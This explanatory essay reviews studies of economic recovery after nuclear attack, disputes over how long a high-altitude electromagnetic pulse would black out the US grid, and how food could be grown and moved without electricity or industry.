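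According to *The Effects of Nuclear War*, most American deaths in the ten-missile case would come within 30 days. About a third of refining capacity would be left, and new refineries would take years to build. The government would ration fuel, giving priority to the armed forces, farms, railways and emergency services. Millions of people would lose their jobs, as in the Great Depression, but the economy would eventually recover. OTA reached this conclusion without a model, relying on its own judgement that a working government could get the remaining fuel to where people needed it most.

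OTA was much less confident about a large attack on military and economic targets, which would kill between 70 and 160 million Americans and 20 to 40% of the Soviet population within 30 days. Survivors would live off stocks at first and would have to restore production before those ran out. OTA called this a race to achieve viability, the point at which a country produces at least as much as its people consume and its machines lose to wear. It could not predict whether either country would succeed. *The Effects of Nuclear War* warns that failure could cause as many Soviet deaths as the attack itself. In a population of about 260 million, that would be another 50 to 100 million people. OTA did not base this warning on a calculation, so it shows only what the agency thought possible.

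### Why one model recovers and another collapses

In 1973 Dresch and Baum, of the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), modelled recovery for the US Army. They used an input-output model, a table of how much each industry must buy from every other industry to make one unit of its product. If a tonne of steel takes a fixed amount of fuel, half the fuel makes half the steel. The model also had rules for growth, which Hill (1987) describes in *Studies of Postdisaster Economic Recovery*. Investment went wherever it would most increase future gross national product (GNP), the total value of what a country produces. New plant took two years to build, and 5% of existing plant wore out each year. In many runs, two dollars' worth of plant produced one dollar's worth of goods a year.

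A simplified version with a single industry illustrates these rules. Suppose plant worth 200 survives the attack and produces 100 a year. In the first year, the survivors consume 75 and invest 25, while plant worth 10 wears out. The stock of plant therefore grows by 15 and annual output by 7.5. At 7.5% a year, output doubles in about ten years. A heavier attack lowers the starting point but not the growth rate, as long as the survivors keep investing a quarter of what they produce.

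*Nuclear Crash*, a 1987 Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study by Sastry, Romm and Tsipis, reports that in the SRI results, attacks of 250 to 1,250 megatons led to recoveries of nearly the same shape. It gives the time to full recovery as within 15 years, while Hill quotes Dresch and Baum as expecting up to a decade after heavy attacks. Dresch and Baum stated that the model assumed steady growth after the second year, and they called their results upper limits.

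Their growth rules could produce strange results. In their simulation of an attack on refineries, GNP falls to 24% of its pre-attack level in the first year and 22% in the second, then jumps to 61% in the third. It jumps because all the replacement refineries start up together after a two-year delay, even though the builders would have had hardly any fuel.

In 1980, the consulting firm Pugh-Roberts Associates built a system-dynamics model for the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). The model tracks stocks such as machinery, goods and workers, and recalculates them every few simulated weeks. Supply and demand can stay out of balance for years in this model, whereas input-output models generally assume that they balance. A shortage in one industry reduces output in others.

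Suppose again that plant worth 200 survives, but a fuel shortage leaves half of it idle. The economy now produces 50 instead of 100. If the survivors need 45 to live on, they can invest only 5, while plant worth 10 wears out. The total value of the plant falls by 5 in the first year and by about 6 in the second, because lower output leaves less to invest. Existing stocks of goods can cover the gap for a while, but unless the fuel supply recovers, the economy keeps shrinking even without further attacks.

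The FEMA model also includes public confidence. When living standards fall, people in the model work less productively or leave their jobs, which lowers living standards further. Hill describes three simulations of this effect. When an attack destroyed 10% of everything, output fell by 10% and then grew as before. When it destroyed 50% of everything, output halved and then stagnated at about a third of what the surviving resources could have produced. Pugh-Roberts then repeated the 50% attack with confidence held at its normal level, and growth resumed. The firm concluded that decline would begin at between 25% and 50% destruction.

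A system-dynamics model does not necessarily predict economic collapse after a nuclear attack. When damage was spread evenly across the economy, the model's industries could recover, and the long stagnation came from assumptions about how survivors would behave. Letting companies borrow more reversed the stagnation, though growth was slower than before the attack.

### *Nuclear Crash*

Sastry and colleagues used a corrected version of the FEMA model to look for the smallest attack that would collapse the American economy. They wanted to know how far the superpowers could cut their arsenals and still deter each other. The original model treated all energy as one product, so losing all petrol and diesel would have counted as a 30% cut in energy. They modelled liquid fuel separately, so that vehicles without it stood idle until the economy had built new refineries, developed other fuels or made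 different vehicles.

They simulated three attacks. The results in the table leave out any loss of public confidence.

| Main damage | Share of Soviet arsenal | Immediate casualties | Manufacturing capacity lost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and industry | 5–6% | 60% of the population killed or injured | 40% | Collapse within a few years |
| Fuel supply and ports | 1–2% | 20 million killed, 5 million injured | 8% | GNP falls by more than half in the first year and does not recover for decades |
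| Fuel supply, ports and some heavy industry | Just over 2% | 29 million killed, 7 million injured | 16% | Much the same, but less stable in the first few years |

The best-known scenario is an attack on the fuel supply. *Nuclear Crash* states in its introduction that most of the population could starve within months, but its results chapter gives a slower timetable, in which weapons kill about 8% of Americans and almost 60% are dead within two years. Indirect deaths therefore make up about 52% of the population, or about 120 million of the roughly 230 million Americans in 1981, the year of the simulated attack. That is more than six indirect deaths for each direct one.

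120 million deaths ÷ (230 million people × 730 days) = about 710 per million person-days

This death rate is about 95 times that of the 2025 Iberian blackout and more than half that of Leningrad's worst month, and it would last for two years. Sastry and colleagues attribute the deaths to geography, since most American food grows in the middle of the country, many big cities are near the coasts, and almost nothing could carry food between them after the attack.

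They gave a reason to doubt this figure in their own discussion. They thought that large numbers of people might move to the Midwest and work the land by hand, which would avoid mass starvation. The model treats the whole country as a single economy, so it cannot represent people moving towards food. A family in New York might not reach Iowa without fuel, but many people would get part of the way in two years.

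The attack in *Nuclear Crash* also leaves much less fuel than OTA's ten-missile case. According to *The Effects of Nuclear War*, farms used only 4 or 5% of the country's petroleum, so they would have enough if a third of refining capacity survived. In *Nuclear Crash*, less than 5% of refining capacity survives, about what farms alone would need. Fuel for moving food would have to come from stocks, imports or the farms' share. The model combines cars, lorries, trains and aircraft in one transport sector, so it is poorly suited to estimating how many people would survive if nearly all the remaining fuel went to moving food.

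*Nuclear Crash* also warns that the survivors could live at "near-medieval levels" for decades, which does not fit its milder results. In the most favourable cases, GNP settles at just under a third of its pre-attack level. If about 40% of the population is still alive, GNP per person is then up to four fifths of its earlier level. Sastry and colleagues considered GNP per person misleading after such losses, because a much smaller population could not run the same complex economy. Still, medieval conditions would require complete economic collapse, which happens only with more pessimistic assumptions.

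### What the results depend on

Sastry and colleagues ran more than a hundred tests to see which assumptions mattered most. They started from an imaginary attack that killed 40% of the population and destroyed 40% of everything else, then changed one thing at a time.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| None | GNP returns to its old level in about 25 years |
| Half of the casualties are injured instead of killed | GNP is about a third lower in the first year after the attack |
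| No imports at first, normal after 5 years | Little difference |
| No imports at first, normal after 10 years | Collapse within a few years |
| Too little transport for about 18 months | GNP stays at about a quarter of its old level for 25 years |
| Too little transport for 3 years | GNP stays at about a tenth of its old level |
| Mild loss of confidence | GNP is nearly back to the unchanged case within a few years |
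| Moderate loss of confidence | GNP falls to zero within five years |

The result for injuries is counterintuitive. It arises because injured people need food and nursing before they can recover and go back to work, and healthy people have to leave their jobs to look after them. In the model, hospitals also order more buildings and equipment, which arrive after many of the patients have died. The medical sector then has more capacity than it needs for over fifteen years, while other industries have too little.

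Whether the economy survives in the Pugh-Roberts model depends on whether the loss of confidence is "mild" or "moderate". If living standards fall to half of what people expect, confidence drops by 20% in the mild version and 50% in the moderate one. If confidence falls to a quarter of its normal level, three quarters of the workforce in the mild version stay in their jobs at 60% of normal productivity, so they do 45% of the usual work. In the moderate version, half stay at 45% of normal productivity and do about 22% of the usual work. Nobody had measured these numbers in a country after a nuclear attack. Pugh-Roberts had based the psychological part of the model on accounts of how people behaved in past disasters.

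The speed at which transport returned was also a guess. Sastry and colleagues criticised Dresch and Baum for imposing a two-year delay on rebuilding, but they had to choose a delay too. Their approach was better because they spread the return of transport over about three years and tried several speeds. In their main version of the attack on fuel supply, transport limited the economy for about a year. When they extended this to about two years, the economy hardly recovered. In the version they considered most realistic, which also added a mild loss of confidence, the economy stagnated for a decade and then collapsed. Doubling food imports raised GNP by only about 15%.

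The claim that 1 to 2% of the Soviet arsenal could collapse the economy therefore depends on these additional assumptions. Without them, the same attack causes a very deep depression that lasts for decades. Sastry and colleagues also used "collapse" narrowly, to mean that the national economy would break up into regional ones, with local farming and trade continuing in places.

They argued that their results were, if anything, too optimistic, because they left out fallout, the electromagnetic pulse and nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause. They also made the favorable assumptions that the fighting ended after one attack, that banks and communications kept working and that somebody directed scarce goods to the right places. But they were looking for the most damaging small attack they could devise, so their results are a poor guide to a typical one. They called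 the results "suggestive rather than definitive" and asked readers to trust the trends more than the exact values, a caution that also applies to the 60% death toll.

### The Oak Ridge review

Hill, an economist at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, reviewed about three decades of recovery studies in a report for FEMA. The review came out in the same month as *Nuclear Crash*, so it is a check on the underlying model but not on the MIT team's use of it. It also leaves out food production, which other Oak Ridge researchers were studying.

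Most of the input-output studies in the review found good prospects for recovery. In the late 1960s, Sobin estimated that the US economy could support 151 million people after a large attack. Investing $295 million in four food-processing industries would raise that to 200 million, at a cost of about $6 per additional person. The calculation assumes that farms, railways and government still function well enough to use the new factories.

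Input-output models do not always predict recovery. In 1978 the Federal Preparedness Agency simulated an attack mainly on civilian targets and concluded that national survival was most unlikely, because of serious shortages of drugs and of equipment for power, railways and communications. For an attack mainly on military targets, the same model predicted enough production for survival, provided there were no severe epidemics.

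Hill found weaknesses in input-output models that can bias the results in either direction. The models treat everything an industry makes as interchangeable, which hides shortages of particular goods. They usually cover the whole country at once, which hides the difficulty of moving goods between regions. Both simplifications make recovery look too easy. But the models also assume that no industry can replace a missing material with something from another industry, which makes recovery look too hard.

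Belzer and Roop updated the FEMA model in 1984 at Battelle, a research organisation, and again found that confidence mattered most. Their simulated economy went into a long decline after an attack that destroyed 30% of everything, but it performed far better when they removed the psychological effects. In an earlier system-dynamics model by Hill and Gardiner (a different Hill), the same surviving factories could lead to either recovery or collapse, depending on how well the government managed them.

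Germany after the Second World War gives some real evidence. According to Sastry and colleagues, its industrial production fell to as little as 5% of normal in 1945, although the war had damaged only about 20% of industrial capacity. The economy then stagnated until 1948. Hill mainly blames the occupiers, who kept the Nazi government's price controls, taxed earnings heavily and left far too much money in circulation, so people had little reason to work or sell goods. Production rose quickly after the occupiers reformed the currency and lifted many of the controls in June 1948.

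The German case supports the idea behind the FEMA model, that an economy can produce far less than its surviving factories allow. It supports the idea of a collapse lasting decades less strongly, because better policy ended the stagnation after three years. Germany also received food and fuel from the countries that had defeated it. The United States might get much less help after a nuclear war, especially if the attack had wrecked its ports.

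Hill concluded that nobody had produced a definitive estimate of whether the American economy could recover. The studies could show whether enough factories and workers would survive, but not whether money, law and government would work well enough to use them.

### The 80% survival rate

In 1976 American civil defence planners simulated a Soviet attack with 1,444 weapons in a study known as CRP-2B. They assumed that three to five days of rising tension before the attack would give people time to leave the big cities, and that 80% of the people in the target areas would get out and survive. The 80% figure came from an opinion survey of civil defence managers, academics and contractors.

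In the 1980s, members of Congress and officials said that 80% of Americans would survive a nuclear war, as if the simulation had calculated the figure. Charles Estes, a Pentagon official, explained that the planners had assumed it at the start. By contrast, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) assumed in 1979 that nobody would order a full evacuation of the cities, because it could not predict how a crisis would unfold.

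Projections for the CRP-2B attack put American deaths at 85 to 125 million out of about 218 million people, leaving 43 to 61% of the population alive. Herbert Abrams, a radiologist at Stanford University and an opponent of nuclear weapons, took the loss of hospitals and medical supplies into account and estimated that only 60 million people, or 28%, would survive. His estimate did not yet include deaths from the failure of the food supply.

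## High-altitude nuclear explosions and how long the power would be off

Sastry and colleagues left the electromagnetic pulse out of their model of an economy after a nuclear attack. The pulse from a single high-altitude explosion could cut off electricity across a large part of a continent, and experts disagree about how long the outage would last. A commission set up by the US Congress warned that significant parts of the grid could be out for a year or more. Researchers funded by American power companies expected regional blackouts and a faster recovery. Nobody has exposed a modern grid to such a pulse, so both sides rely on models, laboratory tests and a few measurements from 1962.

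### Three pulses

The explosion produces three pulses in quick succession. The first, called E1, begins when gamma rays knock electrons off air molecules in the upper atmosphere. The Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, and as they turn they give off a burst of radio waves lasting less than a millionth of a second. The burst reaches everything in line of sight of the explosion, though most places receive much less than the peak. Cables act as antennas and carry a voltage surge into the electronics connected to them. The US Department of Energy's *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse Waveform Application Guide* (2023) lists equipment at risk, including communications, control systems and the digital relays that disconnect a line or transformer when something goes wrong.

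The second pulse, E2, lasts a fraction of a second and resembles the effect of nearby lightning. Most power systems already have lightning protection. In *EPRI Electromagnetic Pulse Research Overview*, Horton (2019) expected E2 to have no effect on transmission. It could still do harm where utilities have little lightning protection or where the first pulse has just damaged that protection.

The third pulse, E3, lasts for minutes. Hot, electrically charged debris and air from the explosion disturb the Earth's magnetic field, and the changing field drives currents through long power lines. Engineers measure its strength in volts per kilometre (V/km). Suppose a line is 100 km long, its circuit has a resistance of 5 ohms, and the field points along it the whole way. The two peak values at the centre of the dispute, 85 and 35 V/km, would give:

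85 V/km × 100 km ÷ 5 ohms = 1,700 amperes

35 V/km × 100 km ÷ 5 ohms = 700 amperes

Transformers are built for current that reverses direction about a hundred times a second, but the slow pulse pushes current through them in one direction for many seconds. This magnetises a transformer's iron core more than it can handle, so the transformer heats up, distorts the current and draws far more reactive power, which a grid needs to hold up its voltage. If this happens to many transformers at once, voltage can collapse and black out a region even if no transformer is destroyed. Operators may be able to restart an undamaged grid within hours or days, but a new transformer can take years to arrive.

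### What the 1962 tests did

In July 1962 the United States set off a nuclear weapon high above the Pacific in a test called Starfish Prime. In Hawaii, about 1,450 km away, some 300 streetlights (1 to 3% of the total) went out, burglar alarms rang and a microwave link failed. Crews soon repaired the damage.

Soviet tests over Kazakhstan later that year did more damage because long lines crossed the land below. One test blew all the fuses in a monitored 570 km telephone line and destroyed its overvoltage protectors. Insulators on power lines broke, and some lines fell to the ground. Accounts of the tests also describe a power station fire in Karaganda after a surge in a buried cable, though there is little public evidence for it.

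The Hawaiian results probably understate the danger to a modern grid. The fast pulse there reached about 5,600 volts per metre, while the Department of Energy puts the peak from existing threats at 25,000. Hawaii's power lines were also too short for the slow pulse to drive much current through them. Power companies have since replaced most of their mechanical relays with digital ones. Mechanical relays resist pulses very well, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Ensuring Electricity Infrastructure Resilience Against Deliberate Electromagnetic Threats* (2022).

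The Soviet results are closer to what a continental grid would face, but the published accounts mostly describe what broke. *Electromagnetic compatibility (EMC)* (2002), a technical report from the international standards body IEC, describes the 1962 effects to illustrate how serious a pulse could be. Accounts like this can't be used to estimate what share of equipment would survive. A 1963 treaty ended atmospheric testing by both countries, so there are no later test results to provide that estimate.

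### The Commission's long blackout

Congress created the EMP Commission in 2000, and it issued its main reports in 2004, 2008 and 2017. *Critical National Infrastructures* (2008) gives the fullest version of its argument. The Commission expected the first of the three pulses to disable relays and controls, leaving large transformers unprotected against the currents that followed. It exposed common industrial control systems to a simulated pulse, and every one failed in some way. Some were physically damaged, while others gave false readings or lost control of their equipment. The Commission concluded that the grid in the exposed region would almost certainly collapse.

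The Commission estimated that restarting the grid from its still-working edges might take weeks to months, even in the best circumstances. It also estimated that damage to equipment that is hard to replace could leave "significant parts" of the system out of service for "months to a year or more". Neither estimate describes a year without power across the whole country, which is roughly what the claim that nine in ten Americans would die assumes. In 2017, however, the Commission warned that an extended blackout could kill "a large fraction of the American people", a passage that Mabee (2018), a campaigner for grid protection, quoted to federal regulators.

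The EMP Commission had asked the body that oversees grid reliability whether any model could predict the outcome of so many simultaneous failures. None could, so the Commission based its account of the collapse on expert judgement. In its *Executive Report on Assessing the Threat from EMP* (2018), the Commission added that it had been unable to complete everything Congress had asked of it, but was confident in what it had written.

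### The Institute's regional blackout

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit research organisation, published a three-year study in April 2019. According to Power Magazine, the study found that an electromagnetic pulse could damage electronics and collapse the voltage across a region, but did not support predictions of a nationwide blackout lasting many months or years. EPRI estimated that the fast initial part of the pulse could damage or disrupt relays at about 5% of the places where transmission lines end, or 15% with a stronger pulse.

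The study considered a single explosion, according to EEI's *EPRI EMP Report & Grid Security*, a set of talking points from the utilities' trade association. It also covered only transmission, not power stations or the local lines that reach homes. The headline of Daily Energy Insider's *EPRI report says existing tech would protect U.S. grid against electromagnetic pulses* therefore overstates the findings. Horton, who led the research, said in EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them* that "we don't want people to conclude that EPRI has solved the HEMP problem".

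The Electromagnetic Defense Task Force, a group of military, government and private experts, criticized the study in OTH Journal later in 2019. It pointed out that the blackout EPRI predicted would cut off only about 40% as much demand as the August 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada. The 2003 blackout began when trees touched a few power lines, whereas a pulse could upset relays at thousands of points at once. The task force also noted that relays in the Commission's tests had failed at much lower voltages than those in EPRI's. EPRI did not disclose which models it had tested, so outsiders can't tell whether the relays or the test methods explain the difference.

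The comparison with the 2003 blackout is a good reason to expect a wider blackout than EPRI did. It is less useful for estimating how long the blackout would last, since New York had all its power back in little more than a day. A long outage would occur only if the damage were extensive or operators couldn't restart the grid.

### 85 or 35 volts per kilometre

The task force's main complaint was that EPRI had used a slow pulse peaking at about 35 V/km, calculated by Los Alamos National Laboratory, when the Commission had derived a peak of 85 V/km from measurements of real explosions. The EMP Commission's *Recommended E3 HEMP Heave Electric Field Waveform for the Critical Infrastructures* (2017) explains the method. Soviet scientists had given the Commission magnetic measurements from three places on the ground during two of the 1962 tests. The Commission calculated the electric fields that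 these magnetic changes would have produced over a chosen type of ground. It then used simulations to estimate the field at the point where it would be strongest, which came to 66 V/km. Adjusting for magnetic latitude raised this to up to 85 V/km for the mainland United States. The same method gives 38 V/km for Alaska.

The magnetic readings are the only measurements in this calculation, and the Soviet instruments were not where the field was strongest. The figure of 85 is therefore less certain than the task force implied, though the Commission did not present it as the worst possible case. The Los Alamos figure comes from a physics model, which no one can test against a new explosion.

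The peak also matters less than one would expect from the argument. EPRI's *Updated Late-Time High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (E3 HEMP) Transformer Thermal Assessment* (2022) simulated 11 explosions, one at a time, under several assumptions about the field. For each, it estimated how many of the model's tens of thousands of transformers might overheat enough to be damaged.

| Peak field | How the field is spread over the ground | Transformers at risk per explosion |
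|---|---|---|
| 25 V/km | Commission's pattern | 0 to 1 |
| 50 V/km | Commission's pattern | 2 to 8 |
| 35 V/km | Los Alamos pattern | 13 to 49 |

The Los Alamos field has a lower peak than the 50 V/km field, but in the worst case it puts about six times as many transformers at risk because it covers a much larger area and changes over time. In the Commission's pattern, the peak covers only about 1,000 square kilometres, so a long power line passes mostly through weaker fields.

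EPRI did not test 85 V/km, but its results allow a rough guess. Over all 11 explosions, doubling the peak from 25 to 50 V/km raised the number of transformers at risk from 3 to 45, or fifteenfold. Going from 50 to 85 is about three quarters of a further doubling, so at the same pace the worst case would rise from 8 to about 60:

8 × 15^0.77 = about 64

A starting count of 3 is too small to establish that pace reliably, but it suggests that if the Commission's peak is right, dozens of transformers would overheat, though probably not many hundreds.

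Some of EPRI's assumptions exaggerate the damage. It gave every transformer the hottest result from 89 thermal models, and it assumed that the grid kept running throughout the pulse, which prolongs the heating. Excluding a single transformer design reduces the worst case from 49 transformers to 21. But EPRI counted only heat damage from the slow pulse. It did not include transformers wrecked because the fast pulse had disabled their relays, which was the Commission's main concern, and it did not estimate how the losses would affect the grid.

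### Replacing transformers and restarting the grid

Manufacturers build the largest transformers to order, and the National Academies have warned that delivery can take months or years. In 2008 the EMP Commission counted about 2,000 of the highest-voltage transformers in the United States and reported that utilities replaced or added about 20 a year. It estimated that delivery took nearly three years, including transport, and that factories worldwide made fewer than 100 a year. Factories have expanded since then, but demand has grown too, and by 2024 American utilities were often waiting two to four years for delivery.

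If the United States could obtain 50 large transformers per year after an attack, replacing the 49 in EPRI's worst case would take about a year once deliveries began, and replacing 500 would take ten. Customers would not necessarily be without power all that time, because operators can reroute electricity, move transformers from less important sites and ration the remaining supply, as Ukraine has done. Losing a few dozen transformers would probably mean rationing in some areas, while losing hundreds could leave whole cities without power for a year or more.

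Restarting the grid could be a bigger problem. Most large power stations need electricity from elsewhere to run their pumps and fans before they can generate any. After a blackout, that power usually comes from neighbouring areas, but a pulse might have blacked those out too. Operators would then have to begin with the few plants that can start alone, mostly hydroelectric stations and small generators. They would add power stations and customers in small steps to keep supply and demand matched, because too large a mismatch would shut everything down again. Crews would need working telephones to coordinate this, and many would have to inspect damaged controls by hand.

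Damage to power stations could delay recovery further. The Commission thought some repairs would take months and a few would take years. According to the Congressional Research Service, preliminary tests at a working plant found that the fast pulse would probably disrupt or damage typical power stations. That could mean anything from a reset to a ruined turbine, and the length of a blackout depends heavily on which is more common.

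### Interests on both sides

EPRI told the Senate in its *Written Testimony* that its members supply about 90% of US electricity, and it says more than 60 utilities supported the 2019 research. Utilities would have to pay for any protection that regulators required, unless they could pass the cost on to customers. The task force accused EPRI of a history of producing plausible science that suits the industry. But EPRI's 2022 study raised its worst case for transformers from 21 to 49, a change that utilities probably did not welcome.

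The Commission's supporters have interests too. Several of its leading figures had spent much of their careers on the effects of nuclear weapons, and it contracted research to defence companies, some of which could gain from a large protection programme. Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to judge between the two sides, because civilian researchers generally can't use the military's own worst-case estimates of the pulse.

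### What changed after 2020

Government work since 2020 has brought the two sides somewhat closer on how strong the slow pulse would be. In *Physical Characteristics of HEMP Waveform Benchmarks*, Brouillette (2021), then the energy secretary, recommended testing equipment against fields of up to 50 V/km. He described this as twice the threat as assessed at the time, to allow for errors in the models and for future weapons. The Los Alamos figure falls within the official range of 25 to 50 V/km, and the Commission's is well above it. But the memo sets no standard for protecting equipment and does not estimate how long a blackout would last.

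Sandia National Laboratories' *Electromagnetic Pulse Resilient Electric Grid for National Security* (2020) summarises a three-year programme that produced 23 reports and papers, mainly on high-voltage transmission. In January 2021 Sandia thought that a lot of modelling was still needed before anyone could draw realistic conclusions about the whole grid. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, like EPRI, expected fewer transformer losses than the Commission did, and several studies now treat voltage collapse as a greater concern than many transformers overheating. This makes a very long blackout less likely, but the extent of damage to power stations and controls is still uncertain.

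In *Speed to Power on a Firm Foundation*, a report for a campaign to protect the grid, Waller and Ellsworth (2025) accused the US nuclear regulator of making dangerous assumptions about how well transformers would hold up.

### Solar storms

Severe solar storms also disturb the Earth's magnetic field and drive currents through long power lines, but they produce no fast pulse. In March 1989 a solar storm brought down Quebec's grid in about 90 seconds. About six million people lost power, most of them for about nine hours. The same storm damaged a large transformer in New Jersey. The May 2024 storm, the strongest in two decades, caused no major blackout.

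The American standard for solar storms uses a benchmark field of 8 V/km, less than a tenth of the Commission's figure for a nuclear explosion. Waller and Ellsworth consider that standard flawed even for storms. A storm can last for days, which gives transformers longer to heat up, but forecasters can usually warn operators hours in advance. Quebec shows that a grid can recover quickly from voltage collapse when its electronics still work. But Quebec also had plenty of hydroelectric power and neighbours that still had power, so its recovery is an optimistic guide to recovery from a nuclear pulse.

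### From days to more than a year

The evidence is consistent with very different outages. The numbers of people in this table are invented to show the scale, and the deaths are calculated from the rate in the 2025 Iberian blackout, 7.5 deaths per million person-days.

| Length of outage | What would cause it | Example | Deaths at the Iberian rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours to days | Voltage collapses but little equipment breaks | 20 million people for 3 days | 450 |
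| Weeks to a few months | Many relays, controls and power stations need repair, and few neighbours can help restart the grid | 200 million people for 30 days | 45,000 |
| A year or more in some areas | Hundreds of large transformers or many power stations are ruined | 50 million people for a year | About 140,000 |

A single explosion over the United States would most likely cut power for days to weeks, and for months in some areas. A year without power across the whole country would require much more damage than any published test or simulation has found. Nobody can rule out such an outage, because no one has tested power stations, controls and transformers together. Several explosions, or further attacks on the people doing repairs, would make a long outage more likely.

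The death figures in the last two rows are probably too low, because the Iberian blackout ended before fuel and medicine reserves ran out. An outage of many months would endanger many more people, because farmers could miss a planting season and food stocks could run out before the next harvest.

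## Growing and moving food without electricity or industry

In an outage lasting many months, people could starve because food can't reach them or because farmers can't grow enough. Delivery fails first, and within days of losing power a country can have empty shops while its grain silos are full. Harvests shrink later, when farmers run out of fuel, fertiliser and pumped water. The world would run short of food only if this happened on several continents at once. In one model, a year without power could bring famine to the United States, even though the country usually stores more than a year's worth of food. In other models, if the whole world lost its industry, the harvest would come close to what people need, with little to spare for waste or livestock.

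### The food already in store

Richards (2025), in *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture*, calculated how long Americans could live on their food stocks if every crop died overnight. The stocks would last 21 to 22 months in September, when they are lowest, just before the maize and soybean harvests, and nearly 70 months in December. These figures assume that people eat an average of 2,100 kilocalories a day, throw away about 13% of their food instead of 33%, and don't feed edible crops to livestock or make them into fuel. Stored crops make up about 90% of the September supply. Meat, milk and eggs already in storage would add less than a month.

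Richards was studying a disaster that kills plants but leaves power stations, railways and factories intact. In a blackout the food would still exist, but much of it is maize and soybeans that farmers and traders in the Midwest are holding for animal feed. Feeding the whole population from these stocks would mean moving:

330 million people × 2,100 kcal ÷ 3,500 kcal per kg of grain = about 200,000 tonnes a day

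Twenty long goods trains could carry that much. If they travelled an average of 1,500 km, they would burn roughly 1.6 million litres of diesel a day, less than 1% of the country's normal use. A fuel shortage alone therefore shouldn't cause a famine if the government reserves a little diesel for moving grain. This is another reason to doubt the death toll in *Nuclear Crash*, which comes mostly from a lack of transport.

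The rest of the grain's journey is harder. Railway signals, fuel pumps, telephones and flour mills all need electricity. Lorries have to take the grain from the railway to thousands of neighbourhoods, where officials must decide who gets how much without a working payment system. Dry maize and soybeans take a long time to cook, and many homes have only an electric cooker.

### Venezuela in March 2019

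On 7 March 2019 Venezuela lost power in all 23 states, and the blackout lasted more than five days in most of the country. *Blackouts in Venezuela* (Viscidi and Graham, 2021) reports that about 2,000 tonnes of meat spoiled in the first two days. People looted hundreds of shops and collected water from leaking drainage pipes. Public transport and communications broke down, and most schools and businesses closed.

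At least 26 people died in hospitals, where dialysis machines and ventilators for premature babies had failed. That count leaves out anyone who died at home, and the true toll was probably much higher. Some 28 million people were without power for five days, or 140 million person-days. At the 2025 Iberian blackout's death rate per person-day, about 1,000 of them would have died. Few of the deaths can have been from hunger, because five days without deliveries is too short to starve a healthy person.

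Venezuelans were short of food long before the blackout. *Food Systems in Conflict and Peacebuilding Settings* (Murugani, Delgado and colleagues, 2021) describes a man-made food crisis with deep structural causes. Many families had little food stored when the power failed, which made them more vulnerable than most Americans would be. But they also had more practice at living without power, because electricity rationing had been routine for a decade.

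### A model of food deliveries

Blouin, Herwix and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain*, tested a system-dynamics model against the Venezuelan blackouts and then applied it to the United States. The model connects the food supply to the electric grid, liquid fossil fuels, the Internet, transport and the workforce. Warehouses, for example, take orders and payments over the Internet. The first four need workers, who may have no way to get to work or may be looking for food.

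A company that loses one warehouse can normally send goods through another, but in a blackout the other warehouse has no power either. The simulation study *Blackout and supply chains* (Ivanov, 2022) treats blackouts as a special case because they stop several parts of a supply chain at once.

Blouin and colleagues simulated two disasters. In the first, a large cyberattack severely damages the American grid, and engineers repair it within weeks or months. Food consumption drops substantially, but there would probably still be enough calories for everyone if people shared them fairly. In the second, a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse affects most of the continental United States and recovery takes a year, which could lead to famine.

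The assumption that food would be shared equally matters a great deal. Americans normally have about 3,800 kilocalories of food per person a day before waste, so if deliveries fell by 40%, equal sharing would still provide nearly 2,300 each. But if half the population kept its normal diet, the other half would get about 760, roughly as little as the official ration in the western Netherlands during the famine winter of 1944–45.

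The year-long result is much less certain than the result for weeks or months. Blouin and colleagues think the Venezuelan test showed that the model makes valid predictions, but a year is about seventy times as long as the March blackout. A model that correctly reproduces shops emptying over a few days can still be wrong about what people do in the sixth month, when governments have had time to commandeer trains and families to leave. The model also estimates how much food is available, not how many people die, and a famine could kill anything from a few people in a thousand to a large share of the population.

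If Richards is right about American stocks, a famine in the first year would happen because food could not be processed and delivered, while grain remained in the silos. The government could then prevent much of the starvation by getting a few railways, mills and fuel depots working, long before it restored power to homes.

### What crops yield without fertiliser and fuel

A long power failure across much of the world would also reduce the harvest. Researchers call the loss of electricity, and therefore of industry, on several continents "global catastrophic infrastructure loss". Possible causes include a series of high-altitude nuclear explosions, an extreme solar storm, coordinated cyberattacks and a pandemic so deadly that essential workers stay at home. A single nuclear explosion would be far too small to cause a failure on this scale.

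Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023), in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, estimated how much this would reduce yields of wheat, maize, rice and soybeans, which together provide 57% of the calories people eat. They divided the world's farmland into squares about 9 km across and collected data on each square's yield, fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation, machinery, climate and soil. They then fitted a regression for each crop, which in simplified form is:

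ln(expected yield) = a + b₁ × nitrogen + b₂ × pesticides + b₃ × irrigated share + b₄ × machinery + terms for climate and soil

The formula gives the logarithm of the yield, so losses from different causes multiply. For wheat, going from the heaviest use of nitrogen to none lowers the yield by 45%, and doing the same with pesticides lowers it by 39%. A field that loses both keeps 0.55 × 0.61, or about 34%, of its yield. Fields that used little of either lose less, so estimated losses reach 75% in parts of Central Europe but average only about 26% in Africa.

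Moersdorf and colleagues assumed that farmers could use leftover stocks for the first year. World nitrogen production exceeds use by about 14.5 million tonnes a year, so they assumed farmers would have that amount instead of the usual 119 million, and cut pesticides by a similar share. They also assumed that irrigation that depends on electricity or diesel would stop at once, but that machinery would keep running for a year. From the second year, farmers would have no fuel, pesticide or factory-made fertiliser, and their only fertiliser would be manure from the cattle they kept to pull ploughs.

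| Crop | Yield loss in the first year | Yield loss once stocks run out |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

Allowing for the size of each harvest, that is a loss of about 30% in the first year and 45% afterwards. No loss in recent history has been close to this large. *The largest crop production shocks* (2026) found that world crop production falls by more than 5% about once every 63 years.

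The first-year figures depend on a generous assumption about fuel. The world's above-ground diesel stocks equal about 147 million tonnes of oil, and farming uses about 111 million tonnes of oil products a year. Running all farm machinery for a year would take three quarters of the diesel, and lorries, hospital generators and the pumps that cool nuclear plants need diesel too. If farmers got a third of the stock, it would last about five months, and someone would have to deliver it to them without grid power.

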